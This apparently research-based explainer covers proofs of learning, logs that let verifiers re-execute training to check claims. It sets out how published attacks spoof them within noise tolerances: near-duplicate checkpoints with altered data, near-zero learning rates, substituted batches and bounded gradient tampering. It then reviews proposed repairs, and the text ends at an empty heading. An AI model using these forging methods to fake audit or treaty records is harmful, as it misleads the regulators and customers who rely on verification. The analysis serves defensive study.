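# Spoofing training proofs inside the wide tolerances that noisy hardware requires

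## What is a proof of learning, and why does checking one need a tolerance?

A proof of learning is a log of a machine-learning training run that an outsider can use to check that the run happened as claimed. The party that trained the model, the prover, saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and settings that produced them. The party that checks the claim, the verifier, picks some stretches of the log, runs that training again and compares the results with the saved copies. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme and its name.

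The two sets of results rarely match exactly, because the chips that train neural networks do not reliably return the same numbers every time. The verifier therefore has to decide in advance how close a result must be to be accepted. On graphics processors (GPUs), the digital chips that do most AI training, the discrepancies are small. Results from analog and photonic chips, which calculate with electric currents or with light, vary far more between runs, so a verifier needs a wider margin for them. That margin protects honest provers, but it may also let dishonest ones pass. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that spoofs a training proof on analog or photonic hardware, so any estimate of the danger has to be calculated from attacks on digital hardware and published noise figures for analog devices.

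### Who wants a training proof

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. The first is settling ownership disputes, where two parties claim to have made a model after a company releases it or a thief copies it. Only the party that did the training should be able to show how the weights came about, and the verifier would be whatever legal body settles the dispute. The second is checking outsourced training, where a model's owner hands the training to contractors or to machines outside its control and wants to know that they did the work. Research on this commercial use continues in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a checking system for organisations that hire outside providers to adapt open models, and in *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers outsourced fine-tuning of language models and treats the 2021 scheme as a direct precedent.

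Proofs of learning could also serve AI governance, where a developer might tell a regulator, or one state might tell another under a treaty, that a training run used a certain dataset or stayed below a certain amount of computation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose checking such declarations by re-running the training between randomly sampled pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) places the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator hands over the whole transcript, so practically every property of the run can be checked there, including the model's architecture, settings and data. Governments cannot use any of this yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates proofs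 of learning as "requires R&D", a tier for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### What the prover logs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's answers are (the loss), and works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

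W_t = W_{t−1} − η · (gradient of the loss at W_{t−1})

Here W_t is the set of all the weights after step t, and the learning rate η sets how far each step goes. This procedure is called gradient descent. One of the test cases in *Proof-of-Learning* was ResNet-20, a small image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights, trained on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128. One pass through the pictures, called an epoch, took 390 steps. The full run of 200 epochs took 78,000 steps.

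The prover saves the weights every k steps. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, k is the checkpoint interval, and the change from one checkpoint to the next is an update. For every step, including those between checkpoints, the log also records which examples went into the batch, a cryptographic fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A smaller k gives a more detailed log but takes more storage. The ResNet-20 run would produce 78,000 copies of the model with k = 1, but only 200 with k = 390, or one per epoch. Developers commonly save that many anyway so that they can resume an interrupted run.

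The prover then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. In cryptography, a commitment is a fingerprint handed over early so that nobody can change the record afterwards. The fingerprints of the training examples commit the prover to its data. Without them, a cheat could publish invented checkpoints first and look for data to fit them later.

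### What the verifier re-executes

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the random distribution that the prover declared. On ResNet-20, the test could tell the weights from fresh random ones after only about seven training steps. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were random starting weights that happened to be good.

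Next comes re-execution. The verifier measures the length of every update in the log and, within each epoch, selects the Q largest. For each of these it loads the earlier checkpoint, fetches the recorded batches, and runs the k steps again. Call the result W', and call the checkpoint that the prover logged at that point W. The stretch passes if

d(W', W) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the ordinary Euclidean distance: take the difference in each weight, square it, add up the squares, and take the square root. If any stretch fails, the verifier rejects the whole log.

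Checking the largest updates has a simple rationale. Honest updates tend to be small, because gradient descent overshoots when its steps are too long. A crude forger who glues together two unrelated runs leaves one enormous jump at the join. Jia and colleagues worked out that if the verifier picked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random, it would have a 1 in 390 chance of hitting that jump, whereas sorting by size finds it at once. The rule also keeps the bill down. Re-executing Q stretches of k steps in each epoch costs Q × k / 390 of the original training, so Q = 1 and k = 39 would come to a tenth. (The weakness is that a forger who knows the rule can influence which updates the verifier picks.)

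### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU keeps many more digits, but it splits each long sum among many processing units working in parallel. Different GPU models combine the partial sums in different orders, and the order can also vary between two runs on the same GPU.

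One such discrepancy is trivial, but training compounds it because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced. Jia and colleagues model this by adding a small random term to the gradient-descent formula at every step. They show that uncertainty about the final weights, measured as entropy, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier therefore re-executes only short stretches of training, each starting from a logged checkpoint. It then measures the distance between the two sets of weights instead of comparing their fingerprints, because even a tiny difference in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint.

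On digital chips, the disagreement is in principle avoidable. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a prover can record the details that fix the order of the additions, such as the chip model, the software versions, the batch sizes and how the work was divided among chips. A verifier could then reproduce the original arithmetic digit for digit. The demonstration so far covers a language model producing output, which is simpler than training one.

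Recording an analog chip's settings doesn't make its computations exactly repeatable. In a typical analog chip, a voltage represents one number and the electrical conductance of a tiny component represents another. The resulting current is their product, and currents that meet on a wire add together. A photonic chip does something similar by dimming beams of light and collecting them on a detector. Currents and light levels fluctuate because heat makes electrons move randomly and photons arrive at random moments, so the same chip, given the same inputs twice, returns two slightly different answers.

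Baker and colleagues see two ways to handle variation between honest runs. A verification scheme can control the source of the variation, though this often has drawbacks, or it can model the variation statistically and look for deviations from the model. They say the statistical approach works only if the random variation isn't large enough to hide the signs of cheating. With analog chips, the verifier has to rely on the statistical approach, so detecting cheating depends on meeting that condition.

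### Where the tolerance comes from

The reproduction error is the distance between an honestly logged result and the result of an honest re-execution. The tolerance has to exceed the largest reproduction error the verifier is likely to encounter, not just the average, because a single failed stretch is enough for the log to be rejected.

For a ceiling, Jia and colleagues use a reference distance, d_ref. Take two models with the same architecture, the same training data and the same recipe for random starting weights. Give them different random starts, shuffle the data differently, train both to the end, and measure how far apart they finish. These are models that two strangers might have trained independently. If the logged and re-executed weights lie that far apart, the verifier has no reason to think that one came from the other. The tolerance therefore belongs in the gap:

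largest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

Raw distances are hard to compare across models. The Euclidean d_ref was about 71 for ResNet-20 and about 58 for ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on a harder image dataset in the same experiments. Jia and colleagues therefore divide the largest reproduction error by d_ref to get the normalised error. A value of 0 means perfect reproduction, and 1 means that the re-executed weights are as far from the log as an independently trained model's would be. For ResNet-20 on GPUs, the normalised error was about 0.001 when the verifier re-executed one step at a time and about 0.96 when it re-executed the entire run, which made an honest prover hard to distinguish from someone who had trained a separate model.

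A normalised error of 0.001 leaves room to set δ anywhere between 0.001 × 71 ≈ 0.07 and 71, but a tolerance within that range can still be too loose to show that any training took place. The upper limit, d_ref, is the distance between two complete training runs, while the verifier is judging a single update, which may be much shorter. Suppose that k honest steps move the weights by a distance of 2, and that the verifier has set δ to 3. A prover who does no training and logs the same weights twice is then only 2 away from the re-executed result, and passes. One rule of thumb in *Proof-of-Learning* sets δ to the average of a few gradient updates. With k = 1, that makes the tolerance about as large as the update it is supposed to test. Security depends on the size of the error relative to the update, and hardware noise increases that ratio.

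### Cheating provers and mistaken verifiers

A dishonest prover can log a fabricated update that no training produced. A thief who has a model's final weights and needs a training history to go with them would naturally do this. For instance, the thief might log a series of points on a straight line from random initial weights to the stolen weights.

A contractor is more likely to log updates from real training that used less computation than declared. Su and colleagues tested several versions: skipping part of each batch, reusing an old gradient instead of computing a new one, and calculating with fewer digits than promised. These updates come from much the same calculation as honest ones, so they can be close to the honest result even if the contractor does nothing to disguise them.

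Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as one that passes verification and takes fewer resources than honest training would have. This definition suits thieves and contractors better than states, since a government that wants to hide what it trained on might be willing to use more resources than the honest run took. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the computation that a prover could devote to forgery, and they list tests for spoofed data and code among the problems that still need research.

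The verifier can err by accepting a dishonest log (a missed spoof) or rejecting an honest one (a false accusation). For a given test, raising δ makes false accusations rarer but missed spoofs more likely. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, point out that tuning δ properly would require a precise model of how noise affects training, and that no such model exists.

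How much harm each error does depends on the use. In the system of Su and colleagues, a provider gets paid only if every sampled stretch passes, so an honest firm that is falsely accused loses its fee. The stakes are higher between rival states, where Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But a state that knows it can blame anomalies on a malfunction has less reason to fear getting caught, and noisy hardware makes that excuse more believable.

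The 2021 protocol's designers argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly, although the central step of their argument was only a conjecture backed by experiments. Other researchers soon described forgeries that took less computation than honest training. In 2022 all seven designers, joined by Fang, published attacks that took even less and worked on ordinary GPUs, where the tolerance can be comparatively tight.

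## How have proofs of learning been spoofed?

The first successful forgery came in 2021, the same year as the protocol, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues). The paper assumes a thief who has a model's final weights and training data but does not know the owner's random starting weights or how the owner batched the data. The thief needs a log that ends at the stolen weights, passes re-execution and takes less computation to produce than honest training.

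An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, with changes too small to notice that make a neural network misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues used the kind of calculation that finds such changes to alter training pictures and control how training on them would change the network's weights.

Their first attempt was the obvious one. The forger trains a new model honestly for a while, then doctors one last batch so that a single step jumps to the stolen weights. This failed. They tried it on CIFAR-10, the ten-class picture set that the protocol's designers had used for ResNet-20. For about the same computing time as honest training, the forged log had a normalised error of 0.28, against 0.03 for an honest log. Fang and colleagues, who could not get the jump to work either, suggest a reason. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20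 consists of some 270,000 numbers that can take any value, so most updates are out of reach. (The mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because a batch of 128 pictures holds about 393,000 numbers. The search still didn't converge.)

### Checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

The successful attack avoids large jumps between checkpoints. The forger fills the log with invented checkpoints that lead from a random start to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the next, and then alters the training data until training on it barely changes the model's weights.

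Call the earlier checkpoint V, the next logged checkpoint W, and the verifier's re-executed result W'. The distance that the verifier measures can be no larger than the sum of two others:

d(W', W) ≤ d(W', V) + d(V, W)

The first term on the right is the distance that the re-executed training moves the model, and the altered data keep it close to zero. The second is the distance between the checkpoints, which the forger has chosen to be smaller than δ. If their sum is below δ, the stretch passes, although no training led from V to W. W' and W are close only because both are near V, but the verifier takes their closeness as evidence that training produced W.

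It is much easier to keep a model's weights nearly unchanged than to move them to chosen values. When a network classifies a batch correctly and confidently, its loss and gradient are both small, so the forger only has to alter the pictures to make them easier for the network to classify. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used this method to cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. They could see no difference between the original and altered pictures.

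The attack also had to pass the check on the starting weights, which covers only the overall distribution of their values. A forger can therefore draw suitable random numbers and still choose which weight gets which number. Zhang and colleagues used this freedom to start closer to the stolen weights.

They count 31 gradient computations for each forged step, one for an ordinary update and three for each of ten rounds of adjusting the data. Honest training took 78,000 steps at one gradient computation each, so the forgery takes less computation if it has fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps. But it also needs enough steps to keep the spacing between checkpoints small.

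Zhang and colleagues looked for that range in experiments with a checkpoint every 100 steps. They counted a forgery as acceptable if its errors were smaller than those of an honest log, and they measured the attack's running time. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures but 100 classes, and ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They also tried a faster version of the attack that adjusts all the batches between two checkpoints together.

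| Dataset | Steps in honest training | Forged steps, batches altered one at a time | Forged steps, batches altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The range for the slower version on CIFAR-100 is narrow, so a somewhat stricter verifier might have eliminated it. On ImageNet, the faster version could produce a log almost as long as the honest one, so a verifier could not catch it just by requiring a minimum number of steps.

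The lower end of each range depends on the tolerance. If the starting weights and the stolen weights are a distance D apart, the forger needs at least D / δ stretches to get from one to the other. Doubling δ therefore halves the minimum number of stretches, and, for a fixed checkpoint interval, the minimum cost as well. (This is simple geometry, not a result that Zhang and colleagues report.)

Jia and colleagues had suggested that verifiers also look for forgery by checking the accuracy of intermediate models, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted their invented checkpoints until accuracy rose much as it does in real training. The attack also worked when the thief and the owner used non-overlapping halves of CIFAR-10, and when the thief had a much slower GPU than the owner.

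### The designers' reply

Fang and three of the protocol's designers, including Jia, responded in a May 2022 blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They accept that the protocol has weaknesses, including the use of one fixed tolerance for an entire run, but dispute how much the experiments proved.

The designers objected that the honest logs used as a baseline had reproduction errors about ten times smaller than those in the 2021 paper. They suspected that Zhang and colleagues had created and checked the logs on the same machine, which would be an unrealistic test. But correcting this might not help the verifier. If honest errors between different machines are ten times larger, the verifier has to allow a wider tolerance, which gives more room to a forger who works by keeping checkpoints close together.

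The other, more damaging complaint is that Zhang and colleagues chose the checkpoint interval themselves, although the protocol leaves that choice to the verifier. For CIFAR-100 they used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, as a fraction of d_ref. In their full paper, Fang and colleagues report that the attack no longer converged when they cut both numbers tenfold, to k = 10 and δ = 0.01. Shorter intervals let the verifier use a tighter tolerance, so the forger has to keep the model's weights almost unchanged between checkpoints. Fang and colleagues think this is difficult because deep-learning software adds small numbers to some calculations for stability, which keeps the gradient from falling to zero even when the network's answer is exactly right.

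This is the most direct published evidence that the width of the tolerance can determine whether a forgery works. However, k and δ changed together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of δ. In another experiment in the same paper, the team's own version of the attack passed on CIFAR-100 at δ = 0.008, an even tighter tolerance. So the checkpoint interval and the success of the data alteration must matter too.

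The two groups also disagree about how much computation forgery takes. Adjusting the data involves taking the derivative of a gradient. Fang and colleagues timed Zhang's code and found that this took more than 20 times as long as computing the gradient itself. They measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a batch. An honest step takes about 3 forward passes, and a forged step with n rounds of adjustment takes at least 43n + 1. With ten rounds, a forged step would take at least 431, about as many as 144 honest steps, and the forgery would stop being worthwhile after roughly 540 steps. Based on the running times that Zhang and colleagues measured, the limit is 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

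The blog post recommended that provers release only fingerprints of their training data, so that a thief has no data to alter, and timestamp their proofs, so that a later claim to the same model fails. The 2021 protocol had already described both remedies. The experiment with two halves of CIFAR-10 suggests that hiding the data would not stop a thief who can find similar data elsewhere. Later in 2022, the protocol's designers published an attack that needs no training data.

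### Updates close to zero

In what Fang and colleagues call the infinitesimal update attack, the forger again places invented checkpoints less than δ apart, for instance along a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights, but this time exploits the learning rate, which the verifier takes from the prover's log. If the logged rate is close to zero, re-executed training barely moves the model whatever the gradient is, so the data can be random.

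The same inequality fails, because both terms on the right, the re-executed movement and the spacing, are far below δ, and so is their sum. But this time nothing has to converge, and the forger does no training. The forger only has to calculate the invented checkpoints, each of which takes at most as much computation as one forward pass. An honest prover who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps does the equivalent of about 300 forward passes between checkpoints.

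Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, repeating each experiment five times. They set the tolerance δ to 0.008 and assumed the strictest possible verifier, which re-executes every update in the log. The forged logs passed with errors far below the tolerance throughout. On CIFAR-100, the errors were less than a tenth of those from the older attack.

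A tighter tolerance wouldn't necessarily have caught them. Suppose that the random start is 71 away from the stolen weights, matching d_ref for ResNet-20. Dividing that distance into 78,000 equal steps gives 71 / 78,000 ≈ 0.0009 per step. The verifier can't set δ much below the honest single-step error of about 0.07 without accusing honest provers. The forger's steps would be almost 80 times shorter than that. (The calculation is only a rough illustration and does not come from the paper, but it uses the protocol's own measurements.)

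Keeping δ secret doesn't help much either. Fang and colleagues criticise the earlier attack for assuming that the forger knows δ, but their own threat model makes the same assumption. Extra checkpoints take almost no extra work in this attack, so a forger who doesn't know δ can space them more closely. Looking for straight lines wouldn't stop the forger, because any sequence of closely spaced checkpoints would work.

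### Why a fixed tolerance fails

Both attacks work because the verifier measures only the distance between the logged and re-executed results, not how far either is from the starting checkpoint. Honest training on a GPU moves the model much further than hardware noise does, so a small gap between the results means that they agree on nearly all of the movement. A forged log contains hardly any movement to agree on, but a fixed δ allows the same gap in both cases. Fang and colleagues found that scaling the tolerance to the length of the update was enough to reject both forgeries.

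A second difficulty is that honest errors vary over the course of training. Zhang and colleagues observed that these errors are usually larger at the beginning, when the model is changing quickly, than at the end. A single δ large enough for the stretch with the largest errors is therefore too large for the rest of training. Zhang and colleagues considered lowering δ as training goes on, but pointed out that a forger could then place the later checkpoints closer together.

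The attacks do not depend on a shortcut for recreating real training, and Fang and colleagues found none when they looked for one. Such a shortcut would be a genuine sequence of training steps that led from a new random start to the stolen weights with less computation than the original training. They first considered reordering the training data. They took a freshly initialised model, trained it on one picture at a time, and measured whether each picture brought it closer to the stolen weights. None did, and the result was the same for a model that had already trained for 200 epochs. Synthetic data also failed, because reducing the distance to the stolen model tended to worsen the ordinary training loss, and vice versa. Finally, they tried a specially designed optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into updates. It brought the model steadily closer, but a large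 gap remained after 200 epochs, the full length of honest training.

These failures suggest that the protocol's weakness lies in how the verifier checks the log, since every forgery the team produced that took less compute than training contained updates that training had not made. They don't prove that no shortcut exists.

One of those forgeries exploits how the verifier selects updates, not the tolerance. The verifier re-executes only the largest updates in each epoch, so a forger can carry out a few genuine training steps with a high learning rate, which makes those updates the largest, and invent the rest. When the verifier checked five updates per epoch, it selected the five genuine ones every time. The verifier can prevent this by waiting until the prover has committed to the log and then choosing updates to check at random. That would not stop forgeries that use near-zero updates,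 which pass even if the verifier checks them all.

### Attacks since 2023

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness in schemes based on re-execution had not been fixed. That is a little harsh, given the results with a scaled tolerance, but Fang and colleagues had stressed that they could not prove their remedy optimal.

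Chang and colleagues describe the near-zero attack in a way that is particularly relevant to noisy hardware. They write each logged checkpoint as the sum of three parts:

next checkpoint = previous checkpoint + computed update + hardware noise

The noise can be anything up to a bound B. The computed update accounts for most of the change between checkpoints in an honest log, but in the forged log it is almost zero, and the forger attributes the entire change to noise. This works as long as each change is smaller than B, so a larger B lets the forger cover the same distance in fewer checkpoints.

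They also broke a different kind of scheme, which checks whether the sequence of checkpoints has the statistical properties of real training instead of re-executing the training. Their forger trains the stolen model on wrongly labelled data while pulling it towards a random starting point, then reverses the order of the checkpoints to produce a plausible history. With checkpoints five epochs apart, the forged log matched the honest one on five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, is supposed to be smaller in an honest log, but it was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forgery.

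Su and colleagues (2026) tested the distance check against a provider who does all the training but tries to tamper with the result. At each attacked step, the provider adds a small push towards a chosen wrong answer to the honest gradient, making the push as strong as the tolerance allows. The attack saves no computation, so it isn't a spoof in Jia and colleagues' sense, but the test measures how much damage fits inside a tolerance. The researchers calibrated the tolerance on honest runs across several types of GPU, then counted how often the provider changed the model's answer. The table gives success rates for two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-4B, and for ResNet-152, an image classifier.

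| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The tolerance has to grow with the checkpoint interval, which gives the provider more room to tamper. A longer interval may also give the provider more steps in which to apply the push, so the tolerance may not explain all of the increase. On ResNet-152, the check failed more often than not even when the verifier re-executed one step at a time, while on BERT-large it mostly worked at 2,000 steps. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate run, the provider changed all ten targeted answers, and ResNet-152's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. When Su and colleagues compared gradients instead of weights, the attack failed at every interval.

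### Attempts at repair

Chang and colleagues propose to test whether a log contains information about real training data. The verifier constructs a small set of synthetic pictures that reproduce the logged path when a model trains on them, then trains new models on those pictures and measures their accuracy on real pictures. An honest log should yield more useful pictures than a straight line between two sets of weights, because real data shaped the honest log's path. With the largest synthetic sets, the honest log led to better models than any of the forgeries in all six combinations of network and dataset. Those models were 1.19 to 9 times as accurate as the ones from the near-zero attack.

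The margins over the strongest forgeries were narrower, as low as 1.07 times, and with smaller synthetic sets the verifier sometimes picked the thief's log. The method also requires several logs for the same model, from which the verifier chooses the one with the best score. That suits an ownership dispute, but a customer checking a contractor, or a state checking a treaty partner, usually has only one log.

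*PoLO* (2025) replaces the distance check with watermarks, hidden patterns that the prover embeds in the weights. The checkpoints form a chain because the watermark expected in each one depends on the previous checkpoint. The verifier accepts a stretch of training if the extracted watermark matches the expected one closely enough and the model is sufficiently accurate. The prover doesn't have to hand over any training data.

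Other repairs keep re-execution but limit what the prover can choose after the fact. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system designed for scientists checking one another's results, the prover publishes the training settings before starting and a commitment to each epoch's checkpoints when that epoch ends. A public source of randomness then determines which stretches the verifier will re-execute. A forger therefore can't pick a convenient learning rate afterwards or arrange for the verifier to see only the genuine updates.

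SciCheck also divides the reproduction error by the distance that the model moved during the stretch. If a forged stretch doesn't move the model at all, its error is 1, which is above the largest tolerance that Nguyen and colleagues used, 0.84. They calculate that if a fraction s of the stretches are fabricated, n random checks will find at least one with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)^n. If a fifth are fabricated, ten checks would find one about 89% of the time. This assumes that the prover doesn't learn which stretches will be checked until after committing to the whole run, and that a fabricated stretch always fails when the verifier re-executes it.

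In tests on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, the system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. Its statistical test of the gradients failed against forgers who copied genuine statistics into their logs, and catching them depended mostly on re-execution.

The most radical fix is to remove the tolerance. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the prover record a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update and replay a random selection of steps. A step is invalid if the replayed result differs at all from the original, which leaves no margin for hiding a small fabricated update. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

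Liu and Sharma's guarantee that honest provers always pass depends on replaying every step exactly. They rely on software that packages each training step so that it can run again without side effects, and they require the prover's machine to run a small program that the prover can't alter. Such software can't make an analog chip repeat its results exactly, so an honest prover using such a chip would fail the exact comparison at almost every replayed step.

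## Can a tolerance on GPUs be tight enough to keep forgeries out?

A tolerance that scales with the size of the update stops forgers who exploit a fixed tolerance by spacing their checkpoints closely. A forger whose updates come from real training is harder to catch, because those updates are as large as honest ones. This forger lies about something else, such as which data was used. The tolerance then has to be tight enough to separate the effect of the lie from rounding error. On GPUs it usually can be, provided that the training uses 32-bit numbers and the verifier has measured the error in honest runs. With the 16-bit formats that speed up much of today's training, the margin shrinks, and in some tests it disappears.

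### Swapping the training data

Suppose a company has trained a model on copyrighted pictures and wants to show an auditor a log that omits them. It keeps the genuine checkpoints. For each batch that contained a copyrighted picture, it looks for a substitute batch of permitted pictures that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. If the auditor re-executes the step with the substitute and gets weights within δ of the logged checkpoint, the log passes as evidence that the model never saw the copyrighted pictures. Researchers call this data forging, and its aim is to hide the data rather than to save computation.

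The idea comes from Thudi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Thudi also helped design proof of learning. The paper is about unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their personal data. A company that could forge its log could claim to have retrained without the data when it had done nothing.

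The forger draws a random sample of permitted examples, makes many random batches from it, and keeps the batch whose update comes closest to the logged one. Thudi and colleagues proved that for any tolerance above zero, the chance that a batch can be forged approaches certainty as batches grow. This is because gradients are averaged over the batch, and averages over large samples from the same population are nearly equal. In their experiments, which removed a single example, they got the error below 10⁻⁴.

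Whether 10⁻⁴ is small enough depends on how large honest errors are. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier papers on data forging had not made this comparison, and measures both errors on the same training runs.

### Honest errors by number format and GPU

Suliman and colleagues trained four small networks. The smallest (1,601 weights) was trained on tables of personal data. The others were LeNet (about 62,000 weights), trained on handwritten digits; a transformer, the type of network behind language models (about 658,000 weights), trained on film reviews; and VGGmini (5.7 million weights), trained on CIFAR-10. They re-executed each step ten times from its logged checkpoint and took the largest Euclidean distance between the logged and re-executed weights.

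They also varied the number format. The standard format, float32, uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Two 16-bit formats are faster but less precise. Float16 keeps about three digits, and bfloat16 keeps between two and three but covers a much wider range of values. "Mixed precision" training uses one of these 16-bit formats for part of the computation.

In float32, the largest honest error for any of the networks was about 10⁻⁶. Each network's largest error was between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ in float16, and between 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ in bfloat16. Moving from float32 to a 16-bit format raised the error by up to three orders of magnitude, for LeNet in bfloat16. Network size and batch size made little difference.

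The error also depended on the hardware. The team trained LeNet on an RTX 4090 or a Tesla V100, then re-executed the training on the same GPU model or the other one. The error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same model and 10⁻⁷ across models. Much of the variation on a single GPU comes from auto-tuning, in which the software runs quick trials to find the fastest way of doing each calculation and may choose a different one each time. With auto-tuning off, re-execution on the same GPU model gave no error, but the error across models rose to 10⁻⁶, ten times the error with auto-tuning on.

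These differences make it easy for a careful verifier to wrongly accuse an honest prover. Suppose the verifier owns an RTX 4090, measures errors of 10⁻⁸ from honest training on it, and sets δ to match. An honest prover who trained on a V100 could have errors a hundred times larger than δ. A verifier who doesn't know what hardware the prover used, or can't get access to it, has to set a larger δ to allow for this.

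### How far the forgeries miss

When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged update differed from the logged one by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in both float32 and float16. In bfloat16 the ratio fell to about 100 because honest errors were larger, while the forgeries were no closer to the logged update.

Replacing one example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. In a batch of 100, each picture has a weight of one hundredth in the average gradient. If the network already classifies a picture confidently, that picture adds almost nothing to the gradient, and any other easy picture can replace it. Good substitutes are hard to find early in training, when few pictures are easy. In float32, with batches of 2,000, the error from swapping one example ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times. In bfloat16, with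 batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the honest error and otherwise about ten times as large.

The forger needs more than one good match, though. Training uses each example once per epoch, so a log of 200 epochs contains 200 batches to forge, including those from the difficult early period, and all of them must pass. This favours a verifier who re-executes early stretches, or all of them.

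Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't fool a verifier who has measured honest errors properly. Their figures also give a rough idea of how much slack that verifier has. If the verifier widens the tolerance a hundredfold to allow for an unfamiliar GPU, full-batch forgeries in float32 still miss by a factor of 100. In bfloat16, the same widening would let them in. (This arithmetic is not in the paper, and the hundredfold difference between GPUs comes from float32 tests, so it may not carry over to bfloat16.)

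The conclusion covers the attacks that existed then, on networks far smaller than commercial ones. A better search could narrow the gap. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic system for proving that a model has unlearned an example, describes one promising target. Replacing an example with its nearest neighbour of the same class becomes highly effective if the neighbour is a "gradient replica", which produces practically the same gradient. Making the prover choose batches by a verifiable random procedure doesn't help, because the forger can use any batch that contains the replica. The proposed defence requires the prover to demonstrate how similar the examples' updates are, so that the verifier can flag suspicious matches.

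Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between how alike two pictures were, pixel by pixel, and how well one could stand in for the other. A verifier therefore can't rely on spotting a replica by its resemblance to a forbidden picture.

### Must the error be zero?

Baluta and colleagues, whose argument Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error. They argue that floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with a fractional part, is deterministic, so a re-execution with the same hardware, software and random seeds should match the log exactly. Any discrepancy then points to foul play. They also proved that the existing attacks could not reach zero error on the training runs that earlier papers had used, so on their view data forging is no threat.

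Suliman and colleagues accept the premise, having got zero error on matching GPUs, but they object that a verifier often won't have the prover's hardware. Between different GPUs, some error was unavoidable even with auto-tuning off. They would reserve the strict rule for cases where the original equipment is available and the stakes are high, such as medical models. In other cases the verifier has to choose a tolerance, and one who is anxious not to reject genuine logs will tend to set it above the errors seen in testing, leaving a margin that a forger can exploit.

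A strict verifier would force the forger to find a different batch with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues examined whether one exists for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. If the batch holds one example, they proved that it doesn't. For larger batches, there are infinitely many if

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

where d is the number of values in each example, b is the batch size and d₁ is the number of units in the network's first layer. A handwritten digit from their dataset has d = 784 pixels. With 32 digits and 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so the condition holds. The team built such a batch, and its gradient matched the original to about 10⁻⁷, well within the range of honest error. A first layer of 100 units would require at least 115 digits, and with 784 units or more, no batch is large enough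 to meet the condition.

The forged pictures generally aren't valid, because their pixels aren't whole numbers from 0 to 255. There is no known efficient way to find a forgery with valid pixels, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that there may be none even for very simple models. A looser tolerance would make forgery easier, because the forger could round each pixel to the nearest permitted value and still pass, as long as rounding changed the gradient by less than the tolerance.

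### Harmful changes to activations and weights

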